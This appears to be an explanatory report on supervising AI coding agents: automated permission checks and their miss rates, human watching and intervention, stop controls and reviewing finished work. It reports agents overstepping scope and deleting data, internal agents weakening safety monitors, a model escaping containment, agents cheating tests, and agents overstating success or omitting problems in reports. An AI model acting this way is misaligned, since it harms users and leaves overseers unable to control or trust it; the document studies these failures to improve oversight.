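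Suppose the booking company's agent cannot log in to the test server and finds a password for the live system in an old file. The engineer never mentioned that password, so the check should block the agent from using it. The agent then receives the refusal, the reason for it, and an instruction to find a safer way and not to work around the block. It might move on to the next library and mention the login problem in its final report.

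After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking a person. If the run has no interactive window, nobody can answer, so Claude Code ends the run. The limits stop an agent from trying one forbidden route after another, but three mistaken blocks in a row at seven in the evening could lose the booking company a night's work.

Auto mode is now the starting mode for interactive sessions on every Claude plan, according to the November edition of the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). Runs started by a script or another program still begin in Manual mode, so a delegator who wants Auto mode's check on a scheduled background run has to turn it on.

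In OpenAI's equivalent for Codex, the agent can act without permission inside a closed-off area called a sandbox. When it needs something outside the sandbox, a separate reviewer agent decides whether to allow it, in place of the user. OpenAI's *Auto-review* stresses that this changes only who reviews the request and gives the agent no additional access.

In an illustration from OpenAI's own use, Trębacz and colleagues follow 10,000 agent actions. The agent took 9,280 of them inside the sandbox, and the other 720 went to the reviewer, which denied seven. After four of the denials the agent found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped to ask a person. Manual approval would have interrupted someone 720 times. In a separate test, the reviewer blocked 90.3% of invented cases in which an agent overstepped its task.

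Cursor also calls its check Auto-review. A small model reviews actions that existing rules or the sandbox do not cover. It can open files before deciding, so it can read a script the agent is about to run, which a person looking at a one-line prompt would rarely do. Gomes and McPeak report that the check blocks about 4% of the actions it reviews. After a block, the agent can often find another way, and only about 7% of chats interrupt the user at all.

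Some of Cursor's business customers had previously seen roughly 40% of actions blocked. That figure is a share of actions and the 7% is a share of chats, so comparing them doesn't show how much interruptions fell. They are also weak evidence of safety, because a check that allowed everything would never interrupt anyone. Cursor tested its check on 6,122 labelled examples from its own developers' work and on invented dangerous cases, but Gomes and McPeak give no detection rate.

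### What the check misses

The 89% comes from commands that were clearly dangerous. Anthropic's earlier account of auto mode also reports a test of the check on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone too far while trying to help. The check missed 17% of them. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the second model identified the danger but treated something the user had said as permission. A request to clean up a proposed code change, for example, does not authorise the agent to overwrite the project's history.

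Detection can be far worse when an agent aims an ordinary command at the wrong target. In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested the checks in Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code on 128 deliberately ambiguous tasks. The tasks came from a benchmark that Ji, Li and colleagues introduced in *Measuring the Permission Gate* (2026). In one task, a user asks the agent to delete old experiment files without saying whose files it may delete, and the agent tries to delete a colleague's.

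The checks allowed 13 of 24 out-of-scope actions in Claude Code (54%), 28 of 35 in Qwen Code (80%) and 78 of 84 in Codex (93%). They blocked permitted actions about as often as forbidden ones. Using a stronger model did not reliably help. For 132 of the 143 out-of-scope actions, neither the request nor anything the agent had found stated the rule the action broke.

Yang and colleagues then added a statement to each request, naming the environment, owner and type of object the agent could touch. On the same recorded actions, the miss rate fell to 8% for Claude Code, 20% for Qwen Code and between 20% and 26% for Codex. Mistaken blocks also fell, to 2% or 3%. When the agents repeated the tasks with the added statements, they attempted no out-of-scope actions in 384 runs.

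The researchers wrote those statements from the answer key, so each one was complete and correct, but a delegator could easily forget a limit. Even so, writing a sentence that tells the agent to change only the test server, and to shut down only machines it rented itself, would take the booking company's engineer less time than answering two or three prompts.

An 11% miss rate also adds up over a long run. If the check misses each dangerous command independently with probability 0.11, the chance that at least one of n commands gets through is:

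1 − 0.89ⁿ

The chance that the check allows at least one dangerous command passes 50% at six attempts and reaches about 90% at twenty. With the testers' detection rate of 13.6%, the chance is already 98% at two. Agents may attempt more dangerous commands when nobody interrupts them, because they get more done. But the testers approved 910 of the dangerous commands and the check allowed 116, so agents would have to attempt nearly eight times as many for the check to allow as many as the testers did.

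Both Anthropic and OpenAI have also had testers attack their checks, and neither presents its check as a guarantee. Willison (2026), a programmer commenting on Anthropic's results in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, accepts that people tire of confirming actions and that auto mode is the better option. But Willison objects to the remaining 11% and wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's security claims. Willison prefers to run agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm. The size of the possible loss supports this view, since one missed command deleted PocketOS's database and its backups.

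### Putting a person behind the check

Having a person approve whatever the check allowed would have added very little in Anthropic's experiment. The check missed 116 of the 1,053 commands, and the testers caught six of those, about 5%. Together they would have blocked 943 commands, or 89.6% instead of the check's 89.0%. At their overall rate, the testers would have caught about 16 of the 116, so the commands that the check missed seem to have been harder for people too.

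Another option is to send a person only the actions that the check flags as suspicious. Yan tried this with a second group of 44 participants. A model allowed eight of the day's 18 actions by itself and passed on the other ten, including all seven that went beyond the task. The participants approved 46% of the overreaching actions. They were no more careful than the people who had to answer all 18 prompts, although 18 may be too few to tire anyone.

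Writing rules in advance did not solve the problem. The 35 people in Yan's third group chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for four types of action, such as spending money or deleting something. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. When asked, they approved two thirds of the overreach they saw, and the group blocked only about 40% of overreach overall. Participants in all three groups reported a strong sense of control, so a delegator's confidence in an arrangement is poor evidence that it works.

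The better argument for involving a person is that they may have information the check does not use. For example, the engineer may know that the company's accountant still uses a database labelled "old", even though this is not in any log or instruction. Yang and colleagues present results suggesting that missing knowledge of this kind causes many errors, but they did not test whether people would catch those errors.

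Anthropic recommends that users review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. Its engineering account says that auto mode is "not a drop-in replacement" for careful human review of such changes, and that switching to it is arguably a step back for someone who already checks every action carefully. Anthropic's testers missed 86% of dangerous commands, but they had to spot one bad command in a stream of routine ones. An engineer who reviews one planned change to the live booking system expects the request, knows what the change is for and can take ten minutes over it, so the testers' results are weak evidence of how well that engineer would do.

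According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code users can set rules that require an approval prompt for chosen actions in every mode, even when they have bypassed the other checks. The booking company could let the automated check handle the evening's work and require the engineer's approval for anything that touches the live system. Nobody will answer a prompt at two in the morning, so the engineer should tell the agent to leave those steps until last.

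## Watching a run and stepping in

Someone who turns off approval prompts can still supervise a run by watching it, as long as they can step in. Anthropic's February 2026 study of agent autonomy similarly describes effective oversight as "being in a position to intervene when it matters", which does not require approving every action.

Approving and watching differ most when the person does nothing. A run that needs approval stops if nobody answers the prompt, while a watched run continues even if the watcher stops paying attention, and its log looks the same as if they had read every line.

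A watcher can also see patterns that don't show up in any single prompt. Suppose the booking company's agent tries to repair the payment library for the ninth time. Each attempt looks reasonable by itself, and only someone who has followed the run can tell that the agent is stuck. But a watcher sees most actions only as they happen, which is too late to stop a deletion like the one at PocketOS, so watching works best against problems that build up over minutes or hours.

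### Why people watch reliable machines badly

Psychologists studied this kind of work in factories and cockpits long before AI agents existed. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that engineers automate a process because the machine does it better than the operator, and then ask the operator to check that the machine is doing it properly. Bainbridge wrote that even a motivated person cannot keep watching a display where very little happens for more than about half an hour. Operators also lose skills they no longer use, yet they need the most skill when something unusual has gone wrong and they have to take over. They also have to know what the process is doing at that moment, and some plant operators came to the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it.

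In *Humans and Automation* (1997), Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley used "misuse" to mean relying on automation too much. They used "disuse" to mean ignoring or switching off automation that would help, which people often do because of false alarms. In experiments they described, people watched an automated system for failures while doing other tasks, and they missed more failures when the system had been consistently reliable than when its reliability varied.

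Blahunka (2026), in *My AI coding agents spend most of their time waiting*, timed a night in which Claude Code agents built 11 features for an iPhone app, one at a time, over 14.6 hours. The model was working for 26% of that time. For the rest, tests, builds and other tools were running, or an agent was waiting for its next message. A person watching the whole run would have spent nearly eleven hours waiting while the model wrote nothing.

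People who run several agents also have to divide their attention. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August 2026 the company's research organisation was using 3.1 workdays of agent effort for every workday of human labour. If its staff had done nothing but watch agents, one at a time, they could have watched about 19 minutes of each hour of agent work.

Taking over is harder when an agent has done the work so far. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) quotes a developer who wanted to make a very small change, something like a font size, and first spent "quite a bit of time" understanding the agent's code. The difficulty may have come from not knowing the current state of the program rather than from any loss of skill.

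An agent's log, which includes explanations in plain language, may hold attention better than the dials and displays studied in the older research. But in the closest measurement for agents, Anthropic's testers caught a smaller share of dangerous commands late in a session than early on, even though they had to click something at each prompt.

### How often people step in

Anthropic's study covers Claude Code and the company's public API, the service through which other businesses build on its models. It measures Claude Code's work in turns. A turn begins when the agent starts working and ends when it finishes, asks a question or the user interrupts it. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The longest turns, about one in a thousand, lasted more than about 25 minutes in late September 2025 and more than 45 minutes by early January 2026, then became somewhat shorter as the number of users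 doubled. Most of the data therefore come from turns so short that users had little time to step away, and they provide little evidence about runs that last all night.

Users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code act without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions. Among users with 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around 10 sessions.

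People interrupt agents more as they approve fewer actions individually. A user who approves each action can refuse a bad one at the prompt and has no need to interrupt. Once the prompts are off, interrupting is the main way left to correct the agent, so some of the extra interruptions may simply replace those refusals. Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, which need more steering, and they may be better at sensing when something is wrong. Anthropic takes the pattern as a sign of active monitoring.

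The pattern fits that reading, but it doesn't show how closely users were paying attention. The two rates are averages for users with similar experience, so those who turn off approval and those who interrupt often could be different people. The most experienced users are also unusual, because the study covers people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and anyone who had reached 750 sessions by the time it was published had averaged about five a day. The interruption rate also counts only the problems that users noticed, so someone who steps in on one turn in eleven might be catching nearly every error or very few.

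Many interruptions have little to do with catching errors. Anthropic had Claude sort 500,000 of them by cause. In 32%, the user supplied missing technical context or a correction, and in 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. In another 14%, users had enough help to continue alone or wanted to take the next step themselves, and in 5% they had changed their minds about what they wanted.

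On the public API, people seem to be less involved in harder tasks. Claude judged that a person had some part in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks, such as editing one line of code, and in 67% on the most complex, such as writing a compiler. Both figures are probably too high, because Claude sometimes identified human involvement where there was none.

These figures are somewhat dated. When Anthropic collected them, new Claude Code users started with manual approval, but interactive sessions now start with an automated action check. The tasks have also grown in value. A later Anthropic report on about 400,000 sessions found that the value of the typical task, judged against freelance job postings, rose by about 25% between October 2025 and April 2026.

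OpenAI used a model to judge whether agents had succeeded at the tasks its researchers gave them, and to estimate how long each task would have taken a person. In the six months of data it published in September 2026, more than half of the successful tasks estimated to take a person four to eight hours involved at least one intervention. Some of these interventions may only have saved time or added a preference, so the figure does not mean that more than half of the tasks would have failed without them.

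OpenAI published newer estimates in November. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that agents completed 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks without human intervention in October, up from 13% in March. For two-to-four-hour tasks, the share rose from 23% to 46%. These figures cannot be combined with the September one, which was a share of successful tasks rather than all tasks. OpenAI also changed its method in between, and it warned that researchers may have changed which tasks they give to agents.

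The November figures are more useful to someone leaving an agent to work overnight. In OpenAI's research work, agents succeeded at roughly one in three tasks of that size with nobody stepping in. Some of the others might also have succeeded if left alone, so the success rate for unattended runs could be higher. The rate also depends heavily on the kind of work. Between August and mid-October, agents succeeded without intervention at an estimated 79% of tasks that involved monitoring AI model training for problems, but at only 25% of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models.

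The rates are far below what a delegator might expect from METR's tests, where the newest models succeed about half the time on tasks that would take a person a working week. This may partly be because METR's tasks come with everything the agent needs, while a colleague's request often leaves something out. People most often interrupt Claude Code to supply context or corrections, which fits this explanation.

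Interventions become rarer as agents improve. Among Anthropic's own staff, the average fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, while Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. But a falling count can also mean that people have stopped checking the work. *The Secret To Long-Horizon Agent Autonomy?* (Gorman, 2026) argues that many programmers who report long runs without any intervention have not noticed the failures. Gorman recommends mutation testing, which plants small faults in a program to see whether its tests catch them, and says it usually shows a high chance that the code is broken without its owner knowing.

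Gorman, who trains software developers, is judging cases that people boasted about online, and those cases may be worse than most. Still, a count of zero interventions can mean either that a run had no errors or that nobody saw them. Both companies partly avoided this problem by measuring success separately, though they relied on a model to judge it.

### What developers do while an agent works

Usage data can't show whether a person was reading the log while an agent worked. Dhanorkar and colleagues asked 17 experienced developers, 12 of them at Microsoft, where the researchers also worked. The developers rarely watched their agents in real time. Most never looked at an agent's reasoning on their own initiative while it worked, and when developers did look, they skimmed.

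The researchers suspect this was because the developers had broken their work into small pieces. There is little risk in leaving an agent alone when it finishes in a few minutes, since the developer will soon see the result. That reason was sound when the interviews took place in July and August 2025, but it has weakened. Johnston and colleagues found that the share of individual Codex users who had submitted at least one task that would take a person more than eight hours grew nearly tenfold in the first half of 2026. If those users still don't watch their agents, a mistake in the first few minutes can spoil a whole night's work.

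The developers relied on rough signs of trouble, such as an unusually long run or a conversation with too many exchanges, rather than watching steadily. One found that an agent would start doing "things I didn't even ask" after 30 minutes to an hour. A participant in Salerno and colleagues' interviews stepped in whenever an agent claimed to have done something but didn't show the changes.

Noticing a problem did not always help, because some of the developers found it hard to correct an agent partway through. One said that an agent given the right context "doesn't get back on track", so the only remedy was to stop it, rewrite the instructions and start again. Restarting discards what the agent has done, so more work is lost the later the person steps in. Newer models may be easier to steer. Many of OpenAI's successful tasks involved an intervention, which suggests that stepping in does not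 usually ruin a run.

People watching a run also depend on the agent's account of what it is doing. One of the 17 developers said this account was wrong about 10% of the time but sounded equally confident either way. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 62.6% of respondents doubted some of the actions that agents claimed to be taking. Even so, 42.1% sometimes skipped the agent's reasoning or read less of it because they were tired, short of time or faced with too much text.

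In the same survey, 107 people answered the questions about oversight. Of these, 40.2% said they let agents run with little active monitoring, 52.3% said they check the result at the end, and 69.2% said they interrupt, redirect or stop the agent when necessary. Respondents could choose several answers, and at least ten must have chosen both little monitoring and interrupting. These people probably adjust their oversight to the task, as do the 70.1% who said they look more closely when the work is important or risky.

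About 32% said they step back once an agent has proved reliable. It makes sense to spend less time on an agent that rarely fails, but Parasuraman and Riley found that people miss failures in just this situation. A good record may also mean little when the task changes. If the booking company's agent has upgraded twenty minor libraries without trouble, the engineer has learned very little about how it will handle payments.

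### Agents that stop and ask

An agent can also stop by itself and put a question to the delegator. Anthropic found that on complex tasks Claude Code asks for clarification more often than people interrupt it, and that it asks more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. The study gives the common reasons for its stops:

| Why Claude Code stopped | Share |
|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% |
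| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% |
| To ask for missing passwords, keys or access | 12% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% |

Claude asks more often about harder tasks, which suggests that it has some sense of its own uncertainty. Anthropic cautions that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions. How often this happens is difficult to tell from usage data, because logs don't show the questions an agent should have asked but didn't.

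Experiments can show when agents fail to ask a needed question by giving them requests with a known gap. Yang and colleagues did this when they used deliberately ambiguous tasks to test automated checks. The agents often overstepped where they could have asked, for example, whose files they were free to delete. But because the experiment was designed to test the checks, it did not measure how often agents ask when they should.

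Other researchers have studied when agents should ask questions. Salerno and colleagues describe an experiment by Zhou and colleagues in which 48 participants preferred to confirm an agent's work at intermediate points rather than only at the end, when a single early error can force a restart. Salerno and colleagues also describe Hedwig, a system by Shukla and colleagues that learns from a developer's decisions and feedback when a coding agent should ask for more input. People's preferences are a reasonable guide to what they will tolerate, but not to how many errors they will catch. A system that learns from a hurried developer may also learn to ask for too little input.

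Almost all of this work assumes that someone is there to answer. If the booking company's agent asks at seven in the evening how to round refunds, and the engineer reads the question at eight the next morning, the run has lost 13 hours. Whether the agent should wait depends on a comparison:

wait for an answer if p × C > W

Here p is the chance that the agent's best guess is wrong, C is the loss from a wrong guess, and W is the loss from waiting. If there is a 30% chance that the agent guesses wrong about the rounding, and a wrong guess would take two hours to fix, the expected loss from guessing is 0.6 hours, or 36 minutes. At three in the afternoon, when an answer is ten minutes away, the agent should ask. At seven in the evening, when an answer is 13 hours away, it should choose, record its choice and carry on. But if a wrong guess would send incorrect refunds to real customers, C is so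 large that the agent should wait even the 13 hours. It can upgrade other libraries in the meantime.

The engineer can also answer some of the agent's questions before leaving. Missing access and vague requests account for a quarter of Claude Code's stops, and an engineer who asks for the agent's plan and questions in advance will prevent many of them. Choices between approaches are harder to foresee, because some come up only when a test fails.

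Blahunka solved the problem by having another model answer, so the run could continue all night. One Claude Code session acted as manager, approving each agent's plan and merging each finished feature after two other models had reviewed it. But the manager could use only what Blahunka had told it or what it could find in the project, so it couldn't replace Blahunka when the missing information was a preference nobody had written down.

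### Alerts, limits and stop controls

Software can do some of the watching, because several of the signs developers look for are easy to measure, such as a run that has lasted too long or a command that the agent keeps repeating. Alerts could catch many of the cases in which Claude Code was slow, stuck or excessive, which account for 17% of interruptions. They would help less with the 32% in which the user supplied context or a correction, because the software would need the information that the agent lacked.

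The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* describes a more ambitious system at OpenAI. Classifiers, small models that sort activity into normal and suspicious, pass anything suspicious to an automated investigator, which can page staff. OpenAI says the monitoring uses roughly 20% of the computing power used to run the models it monitors. Agents must not be able to tamper with such a system. EconoTimes reports that, according to OpenAI, two of the company's internal coding agents weakened safeguards meant to flag bad behaviour.

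At night, an alert is useful only if it wakes someone who will act on it, and false alarms make that less likely. Suppose something goes badly wrong with the booking company's agent on one night in a hundred. The alarm rings on 90% of those nights, but also on 5% of the nights when all is well. The chance that a given call is real is:

(0.01 × 0.90) / (0.01 × 0.90 + 0.99 × 0.05) ≈ 0.15

About 85% of the calls would wake the engineer unnecessarily. The engineer would probably soon silence the phone, which is what Parasuraman and Riley meant by disuse.

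Limits on spending rate and running time work even when nobody is watching the agent. If the engineer sets both, the agent cannot spend more than the maximum rate multiplied by the maximum time. For example, if it can rent at most two machines at $2 an hour each, and they shut down automatically after eight hours, the machines cannot cost more than $32. This holds even if the engineer sleeps until noon and the billing figures arrive a day late, because neither limit depends on those figures. The limits have to be set in the cloud account rather than given to the agent as instructions.

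Limits can also stop runs that are working properly, and they need updating as use grows. At OpenAI, the median researcher's agents used a little over $600 of computing a day at list prices in mid-August and $2,400 in October. A daily cap set at twice the August level would have cut off an ordinary day's work in October. Limits on money or time also won't catch errors that don't make a run longer or more expensive, such as a fault that charges customers twice.

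A stop control lets a person or a program end a run at once. It can fail when someone needs it, as Summer Yue's did. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that OpenAI's also failed, in September 2026. In November, OpenAI described a central system for stopping the models in its research work. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, the system halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. It also halts the output if the control system itself goes down, so that a run doesn't continue without a working stop control.

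The 35 seconds start when someone decides to act, so they are only the last part of the delay. The earlier formula for losses can include the rest:

loss = L₀ + r × (D + S)

L₀ is still the immediate damage, r is the further loss per hour, and D is the detection delay. S is the time from noticing the problem to stopping the run, including the time spent deciding. The DN42 cloud bill grew by about $270 an hour on average, so 35 seconds cost less than $3, while the day that passed before anyone noticed cost thousands. A 35-second stop would have been too slow to save PocketOS's database, and it would have made little difference at Hugging Face, where OpenAI's decisive alert came six days after the intrusion ended.

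While the delegator sleeps, something else has to trigger the stop control. The booking company could connect it to the alarm, so that the run pauses if the engineer does not answer within ten minutes. The company would then lose some of the night's work to a false alarm, but the agent would no longer keep running just because the engineer's phone was on silent. The pause also has to cover what the agent has already started. Rented machines keep adding to the bill after the agent stops, and an email scheduled for six in the morning will still go out.

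## Reviewing the work once it is finished

Reviewing the work after a run takes far less of a person's time than watching the agent do it. The agent works overnight without interruption, and the engineer checks the result once, at eight in the morning.

Reviewing finished work is effective only if the error is visible in the result and its effects can still be corrected when the reviewer finds it. A morning review could not have saved PocketOS's database. Most mistakes in the booking company's new code are still easy to correct at eight, but it is less certain that the engineer will see them.

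### Defects that look like finished work

A silent defect is an error that triggers no warning and passes the supplied checks. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) tested how often people catch such defects. They gave 36 people who knew at least basic Python six short tasks each. In every task, a coding agent wrote one function, such as adding up the charges on a gym member's account. The researchers arranged the agent's output so that each participant got two correct functions, two with a visible failure (the supplied checks failed and a comment explained why) and two with a silent defect. Participants could read the code, edit it, run it on their own inputs and question the agent. They had to get the supplied checks to pass before moving on, and they knew these checks covered only basic functionality.

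Participants resolved 28 of the 71 silent defects with a usable outcome (39%). In 34 of the 43 misses (79%), they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5. Confidence was almost as high after a miss as after a catch, so it was a poor guide to whether a defect remained.

In 65 of the 71 tasks, participants did something beyond running the supplied checks, but much of it could not have exposed the defect. In the billing task, the function was supposed to subtract refunds and ignore cancelled charges, but the agent's version ignored both. Rerunning the supplied example would not necessarily reveal this, nor would testing a cancelled charge. Testing a charge followed by an equal refund would, because the balance should be zero. Participants produced evidence of the defect in 35 tasks, recognised it as such in 30, and fixed the defect in 26 of those. They fixed two more defects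 without a targeted test.

Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the silent defects they resolved and 5.8 minutes on those they missed. Some of the extra five minutes went to repairs, so the difference in time spent looking was smaller. Advanced programmers did better than beginners (57% against 17%), though there were only seven advanced programmers and six beginners. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

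The 39% depends heavily on which defects the researchers planted. Participants resolved 75% of the billing defects but only 8% of those in a timetable function that merged back-to-back classes into one. The engineer has more at stake than the study's participants, but has to review several dozen upgrades instead of one function. The engineer also has less reason to be suspicious than the participants did, since two thirds of the agent's functions in the study were wrong.

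### Does scrutiny fade as the agent succeeds?

Visible failures seemed to make participants more attentive, but only briefly. Participants resolved 12 of 24 silent defects (50%) when the previous task had failed visibly, and one of 11 (9%) when a correct task came between the visible failure and the silent defect. The evidence that the effect fades quickly is only suggestive, because those 11 cases came from six people, and participants who met the silent defect before any visible failure in that round did about as well as those who met it afterwards.

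There is much more data on reviewers of real projects. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) studied 11,429 reviews by 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten agent-written changes to public software projects in 2025. They sorted the reviews into tenths by how much experience the reviewer had with agents' code at the time. The approval rate rose from 27.9% in the least experienced tenth to 42.4% in the most experienced. Many of the other reviews contained comments but no verdict. Requests for changes halved, and comments on particular lines fell by 22%, from 1.01 to 0.79 per review.

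Each tenth pools everyone's reviews, so the busiest reviewers may dominate the later tenths. Comparing each person's earlier and later reviews gives a smaller rise, from about 30% to 37%.

Yu and colleagues think the best explanation is habituation, in which people approve by reflex after many good experiences. The rival explanation is that the agents improved. Their developers updated them during 2025, and better code deserves more approvals and needs fewer comments. The study has no direct measure of code quality that could show which explanation is right.

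The study compares agents' code with human code from the same projects. In January, reviewers approved 31% of agents' changes and 38% of human ones, but by June their approval rate was ten percentage points higher for agents' changes than for human ones. This makes it unlikely that reviewers had become more lenient about everything. The comparison doesn't help much in determining whether reviewers had grown used to agents' code or the code had improved, since either would raise approvals for agents' code alone.

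A reviewer's experience predicted approval better than the date did. This favours habituation over better agents as the explanation, because improvements in the agents would depend on the date. But each reviewer's experience also grows over time, so the two explanations are hard to separate. Reviewers also still question agents' work. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) found that human reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds of discussion on AI-generated code than on human-written code. Reviewers seem to comment less on agents' code as they gain experience, but it is not yet known whether they miss more.

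### What passing tests establish

A reviewer short of time will first check whether the tests pass. In March, METR (2026) had four maintainers, the people who decide what goes into an open-source project, review 296 AI-written changes without knowing who or what had written them. They would have rejected roughly half of the changes that had passed the automated tests. That figure is adjusted for the maintainers' strictness, since they also rejected about a third of a sample of human-written changes that their projects had accepted.

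Some of the rejections were about style, which tests don't measure, but others were for code that failed to solve the problem or broke something else. The newest model in the study dates from late 2025 and the agents had no chance to revise their work, so the share may be lower today. *SWE-ABS* (2026) looked at more serious faults in 100 agent-written changes that had passed the original tests but failed stricter ones. It found that 47 had logic errors and 35 were incomplete, typically handling the main case but missing rarer ones.

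An agent can also pass a test by cheating. In June, METR (2026) estimated that GPT-5.6 Sol completes half of the tasks that take a human about 11 hours, if attempts to cheat count as failures. Counting them as successes raised the estimate to over 270 hours.

Agents often write the tests themselves. *SWEPatchTest* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) had agents write tests for 619 programming problems, then ran the tests on 82,579 solutions already labelled right or wrong. GPT-5.6 Sol's tests rejected 88.6% of the wrong solutions on average, but they rejected every wrong solution on only 47.7% of the problems and accepted only half of the right solutions. The labels came from official tests that sometimes check details missing from the problem description, so a few of these disagreements may not be the agent's fault.

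Those tests checked solutions from many different agents. When an agent tests its own work, the same misunderstanding can affect both the code and the test. If it wrongly assumes that refunds work like cancellations, it will write refund code that calculates the wrong total and a test that expects that total.

The engineer could read the tests to see whether they make sense, but people are not good at this. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman and Murali (2026) showed 86 programmers short functions, each with an AI-written statement of what must be true of the function's output. The programmers judged correct statements accurately 74% of the time and incorrect ones 49% of the time, which is about chance. They were equally confident in both judgments. Adding a plain English explanation did not help overall, and poor explanations made people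 more confident.

### What an agent's own report establishes

The other quick source is the agent's summary of what it did. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) compared 435 such summaries from real coding sessions with the records of the work, and found that 37% contained at least one claim that the records contradicted or did not support. An unsupported claim may still be true. The sessions came from early adopters working on public projects, so the rate could differ for other users and projects.

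The team also studied 339 claims that agents had withdrawn or corrected after a user challenged them. In 69% of these, the agent had overstated its success, often after doing real work. One agent merged the changes it was asked to merge, passed 225 tests, uploaded the result and reported "Done". But it had uploaded it to the wrong place, and the user found out only because the original request still showed conflicts.

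Agents' admissions of failure seem to be more reliable than their claims of completion. In *AgentSWE* (2026), a benchmark in which coding agents build other agents, the records contradicted nine final reports, all of which claimed that the work was complete. The records contradicted none of the 21 reports that admitted partial completion or failure.

How far to believe "done" depends on how often the agent succeeds. Suppose it succeeds in a share s of its runs and always reports those correctly, and also reports a share f of its failed runs as finished. The chance that a run reported as finished has in fact failed is:

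(1 − s) × f / (s + (1 − s) × f)

*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) puts f at about 0.76 for one set of tasks in personal apps, among agents that state explicitly when they have finished. At that value, an agent that succeeds nine times in ten is wrong about 8% of the time when it reports success. An agent working at the limit of its ability, where it succeeds half the time, is wrong in 43% of such reports. The value of f will vary with the agent and the task, but the same report from the same agent deserves less trust on a harder task.

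A report can also mislead without containing a false sentence. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, October 2026) describes an experiment in which the research group Epoch AI asked two models to invent a better way of training AI. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the gain from a method human researchers had recently published, and Claude Fable 5 achieved no real improvement. Both models had rerun nearly identical experiments, which can make a useless method look good by luck, and the transcripts show that both recognised this. Fable 5 mentioned the reruns only in passing in its write-up, and Sol left them out. Both also presented existing ideas as new. According to Owen and Bye, the write-ups were not directly untrue, but people had to check every result. A reviewer who compared each sentence with the evidence could have missed the problem with the reruns, which shows up only in a list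 of everything the agent tried.

### Checks that don't share the agent's mistake

A check is independent of the agent if the cause of the agent's error would not also make the check pass. Having a different person or program run the check is not enough. If the engineer reruns the agent's own refund test, it will pass again.

The surest way to check an agent's work independently is to compare it with correct answers that the agent had no part in producing. The Decoder's *AI coding agents can modernize research software* describes eight projects in which scientists used agents to update or rewrite research programs. In one, an agent rewrote a statistics package, and the new version's results looked plausible. The researchers then ran it on thousands of datasets they had generated with known answers, and found a bug that earlier comparisons had missed. The leader of another project built a separate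 set of tests and never let the models judge their own accuracy. These are participants' own accounts of completed projects, so they show that such checks can work but not how often they do.

The booking company's engineer can run last month's bookings and refunds through the upgraded system and compare the totals with figures the accountant has already approved. If nobody received a partial refund last month, the comparison will miss a fault in partial refunds. Known answers are often harder to find outside software. Someone who delegates market research has no old version to compare it with and may have to look up a sample of the sources.

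A second AI model can also do the checking. *The End of Code Review* (2026) argues that human review of agents' code gives no genuine assurance, because people approve whatever looks right and passes its tests. It proposes that an independent agent review the code and that people step in only when an agent is unsure or the change is risky. The laboratory study only partly supports this criticism of human review. Participants resolved 39% of silent defects, which is poor but still gives some assurance, and careful participants did much better.

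AI reviewers have weaknesses of their own. According to *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, AI judges took confident closing statements and long, complicated series of actions as signs of success. Zhong, Noei and colleagues found that developers adopt only 16.6% of the changes AI reviewers suggest, compared with 56.5% of those from human reviewers. The AI suggestions may be worse, or developers may be ignoring good ones.

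The second model's instructions greatly affect how well it reviews. Yang, He and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra the agents' reports and the records of the work. It caught 60% of the unfaithful claims when asked only whether it could find any, and 87%, with fewer false alarms, when told to check the claims one at a time for typical faults. This method checks what the agent reported, so it can miss defects the report doesn't mention.

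### Ways to catch more

The clearest lesson from the laboratory study is to test a specific requirement. Participants fixed 26 defects in the 40 tasks where they examined a risk that arose from the requirements, and two in the other 31. Better programmers may choose better tests, so the method may not explain the whole difference. Still, before leaving at six, the booking company's engineer could write down a few requirements, such as "a full refund brings the balance to zero", and test them in the morning before reading the agent's summary.

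Participants also improved after learning what they had missed. The researchers showed them the results of their first three tasks, and the share of silent defects they resolved rose from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second. They checked about as often as before, but more of the checks were relevant. Practice may explain some of the gain. Reviewers at work rarely get this kind of feedback, because the defects they miss often go undiscovered. A team could provide it by planting a few known defects in the changes it reviews.

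A second reviewer helps less than one might expect, because defects that are hard for one reviewer to find tend to be hard for the next. If two people with the participants' success rates had reviewed each task separately, they would together have missed about 41% of the silent defects, compared with 61% for one person. They would still have missed the timetable defect 84% of the time.

Other proposals have little evidence to support them so far. Yu and colleagues suggest rotating reviewers and rechecking long runs of approvals, but did not test either. In *A Governance Methodology Layer for AI-Assisted Software Development*, Kwon (2026) found that an AI reviewer following a structured procedure caught 62% of known defects, against 50% with an unstructured prompt. The test covered only eight defects in five pieces of work, so the difference is a single defect.

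### What the engineer finds at eight o'clock

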